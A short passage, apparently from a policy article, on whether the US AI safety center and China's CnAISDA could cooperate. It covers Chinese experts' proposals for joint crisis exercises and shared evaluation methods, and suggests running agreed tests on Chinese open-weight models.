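Chinese experts have asked for similar exchanges, with conditions. Xiao Qian proposes joint or parallel exercises in which officials rehearse an AI crisis, and work on shared terms and evaluation methods. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants the countries to exchange methods for testing models and reporting incidents, but says China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone, according to AI Safety in China. The US center's mission to ensure American dominance of AI standards makes that objection harder to answer.

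Chinese open-weight models would be a practical starting point for joint testing. The US center already tests them, several of CnAISDA's members could do the same, and neither side would have to hand over a secret model. If both teams ran an agreed test on the same model, they would learn whether their methods gave comparable results before an emergency forced them to rely on each other's judgement.
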